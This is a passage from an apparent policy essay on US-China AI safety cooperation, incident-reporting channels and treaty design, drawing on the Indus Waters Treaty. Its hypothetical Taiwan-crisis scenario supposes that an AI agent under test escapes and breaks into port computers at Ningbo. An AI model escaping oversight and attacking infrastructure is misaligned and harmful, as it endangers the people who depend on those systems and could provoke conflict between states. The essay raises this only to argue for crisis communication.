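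These dangers vary a good deal with what the two sides share. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) judged four kinds of work by whether cooperation might advance dangerous AI everywhere, help a rival catch up, reveal other secrets, or give a rival an opening for sabotage.

| Kind of work | Main dangers | How to reduce them |
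|---|---|---|
| Verification, such as checking how much computing a training run used | Inspectors learn about a data centre's hardware and security; a rival hides a flaw that lets it fake compliance | Develop the tools in public and pay people to find flaws |
| Protocols, such as a shared definition of an AI incident | A government steers the rules to suit its own companies | Write down only what both sides already know |
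| Infrastructure, such as shared computers and software | A rival uses it to build more capable or harmful systems, or tampers with it | Share general testing software that reveals little |
| Evaluations of what models can do | Methods for getting a model's best performance also improve the model; some tests reveal security secrets | Stick to less sensitive subjects, such as false or biased answers |

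Bucknall and colleagues concluded that verification and protocols are the less challenging areas for rivals to cooperate on, but they did not advise against cooperating on the other two. They considered only the risks of cooperation, not its benefits, and relied on judgement rather than measurements. RAND similarly concluded that risk-management procedures and incident reporting are safer than technical work. It added that Americans could learn something, because all three of China's AI regulations at the time required some form of incident reporting.

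By these criteria, the incident reports in the imagined arrangement would be safer to share than the methods of testing for dangerous abilities. The reports can be fairly harmless if officials agree on what to leave out. The testing methods are among the riskiest things to share, though Sheehan thinks they could also be among the most valuable. If the technical details prove too sensitive, he suggests that the two sides discuss their general approaches to testing instead.

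More surprisingly, an arrangement that never grew could still help with verification, which governments would need to enforce capability limits. Engineers from both countries could work on ways to prove how much computing a company had used, years before either government was willing to accept a limit. Working methods would not make the governments willing to agree, but they would remove the excuse that a limit couldn't be verified.

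### A suspension during a crisis over Taiwan

Taiwan is the most likely reason for one side to cut off an AI channel. China claims the island, and the United States sells it arms. According to a headline in *APEC live* (2026), Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that November to "do right thing" on Taiwan.

China has suspended talks with the United States because of Taiwan before. In August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited the island, China cancelled three sets of military talks, including one on safety at sea. It also suspended cooperation in five other fields, among them climate change and drug control. The two countries' leaders did not agree to restore the military talks until November 2023.

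A similar crisis might unfold this way in 2029. By then, duty officers in Beijing and Washington answer AI alerts within an hour, companies' explanations follow within three days, and engineers meet every three months. Chinese coastguard ships begin stopping cargo vessels bound for Taiwan, and Washington imposes sanctions. Two days later Beijing suspends the AI channel as punishment, a step Washington could just as easily have taken.

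At first nobody notices a difference. On the fifth day, an AI agent that an American company is testing escapes and starts breaking into computers at the port of Ningbo. If the channel were open, an American officer could name the model and the company, list the addresses the agent was using, and report that engineers were shutting it down. Chinese engineers could check some of this against their own records.

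Without the channel, Chinese officials discover the break-in themselves, at a port their navy might need, in a week when they expect an American cyberattack. The US embassy can still send a message, but it may arrive hours later, through diplomats who cannot answer technical questions. Chinese officials would also expect the Americans to deny an attack anyway. China suspended the channel to punish Washington, but as a result its own commanders have to guess whether the break-in is an American attack.

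Other losses take longer to appear. Over the next few weeks, Chinese developers do not hear what caused the escape and may repeat the mistake. After three months, the engineers miss a meeting. They still have the testing methods they shared, but these become less useful with each new generation of models. After a year or two, many of the officers who knew each other have moved to other jobs.

Some contact might continue through other channels. Brookings and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security since October 2019, but its members could not issue an official alert. In September 2026 the two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). A military line would help if both sides kept answering it, though the officers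 at either end might know nothing about an accident at a private company.

In 1965, canal deliveries under the Indus treaty failed while yearly payments and meetings continued, so the most urgent duties were the first to lapse. That pattern would be worse for an AI safety arrangement, because urgent alerts are the most valuable part of the channel. Even an open channel might not be enough, since Chinese officials could suspect that an alert was a cover story. Years of accurate reports about smaller accidents would make the alert easier to believe, and an arrangement can build up that record just by lasting.

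### Design choices and their costs

The treaty's record suggests some ways to make an AI arrangement last and stay useful. These are inferences from one case, and dams change much more slowly than AI does, so it helps to check them against other agreements. In *The Continent of International Law* (2016), the political scientist Barbara Koremenos studied a random sample of 234 international agreements, many of them on security.

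The most obvious lesson is to insulate AI safety from other disputes. A clause like Article XI could provide that using the AI channel concedes nothing on Taiwan, chips or trade, so that officials could answer an alert without first asking what a reply would imply about those issues. Sheehan also wants to keep AI safety out of bargaining over chips, because he doubts that a government will work seriously on safety as a favour to another country.

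The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 is evidence that an arrangement can last when it is kept separate from other disputes. American and Soviet naval officers met every year to discuss dangerous encounters between their ships, and they kept meeting after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979. Sean Lynn-Jones, who studied the agreement in the 1980s, attributed much of its success to its low profile and to the fact that naval officers ran it. The drawback of this separation is that the agreement never led to limits on the size of either navy. Leaders who cannot link AI safety to other issues also cannot offer concessions on those issues to extend a safety agreement. The separation also lasts only while both governments want it, as India showed in 2025 when it suspended the Indus Waters Treaty after an attack in Kashmir.

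Scheduled revision would avoid a problem with the Indus treaty, whose 1960 design rules India could not change without Pakistan's consent. The duty to warn could be permanent, while the list of reportable incidents would expire every year unless both sides renewed or replaced it. Koremenos found that governments tend to choose agreements of limited length when they are unsure how the benefits will turn out, as they would be with AI. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty initially ran for 25 years, and its members extended it indefinitely in 1995.

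But each renewal gives a dissatisfied government a chance to demand something unrelated. If the old list stayed in force when talks failed, no government could block renewal to win such demands. The side that preferred the old list, though, would have no reason to negotiate, which was much like Pakistan's position on the Indus.

Rules for suspension would have made India's decision to hold the treaty in abeyance clearer, even if India had ignored them. An AI agreement could require a government to give 30 days' notice, name the duties it was suspending and state what would end the suspension. The suspension could lapse after 90 days unless the government renewed it publicly. In April 2025 India gave no notice and did not list the duties it was suspending. It made ending the suspension conditional on Pakistan ending its support for terrorism, but never said what would satisfy that condition.

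The drawback is that such rules make suspension respectable. A government that would hesitate to break an agreement openly may be willing to leave it under its own rules. Arms-control treaties commonly let a member withdraw after some months' notice, and the United States used such clauses to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019.

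A single agreed route for disputes would prevent a repeat of the rival requests of 2016, which delayed both cases for more than five years. In an AI arrangement, a dispute could go first to the officials who run the channel, then to a small joint panel of engineers, then to the two leaders. But a government could block the whole process by stalling at one stage. An outside judge would help prevent this, but would need to see company secrets. Koremenos found that only about half of the agreements she studied had a formal dispute procedure, so an incident channel could probably start without a court.

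The duty to give urgent warnings most needs protection in a crisis. The two governments could put it in a short, separate agreement that neither may suspend, and leave meetings and testing methods in one that they could interrupt. Even after India stopped carrying out the Indus treaty, it warned Pakistan of a flood in August 2025 and called the warning humanitarian. Similarly, in 2023 Russia suspended its part in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, but said it would keep giving notice of missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement.

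Governments may resist promising to keep talking in circumstances they cannot foresee. They could no longer break off talks as an easy way to show anger, and might choose a more dangerous way instead. They would also have to accept that a hostile government could send a false warning to disguise an attack as an accident or to see how the other side responds.
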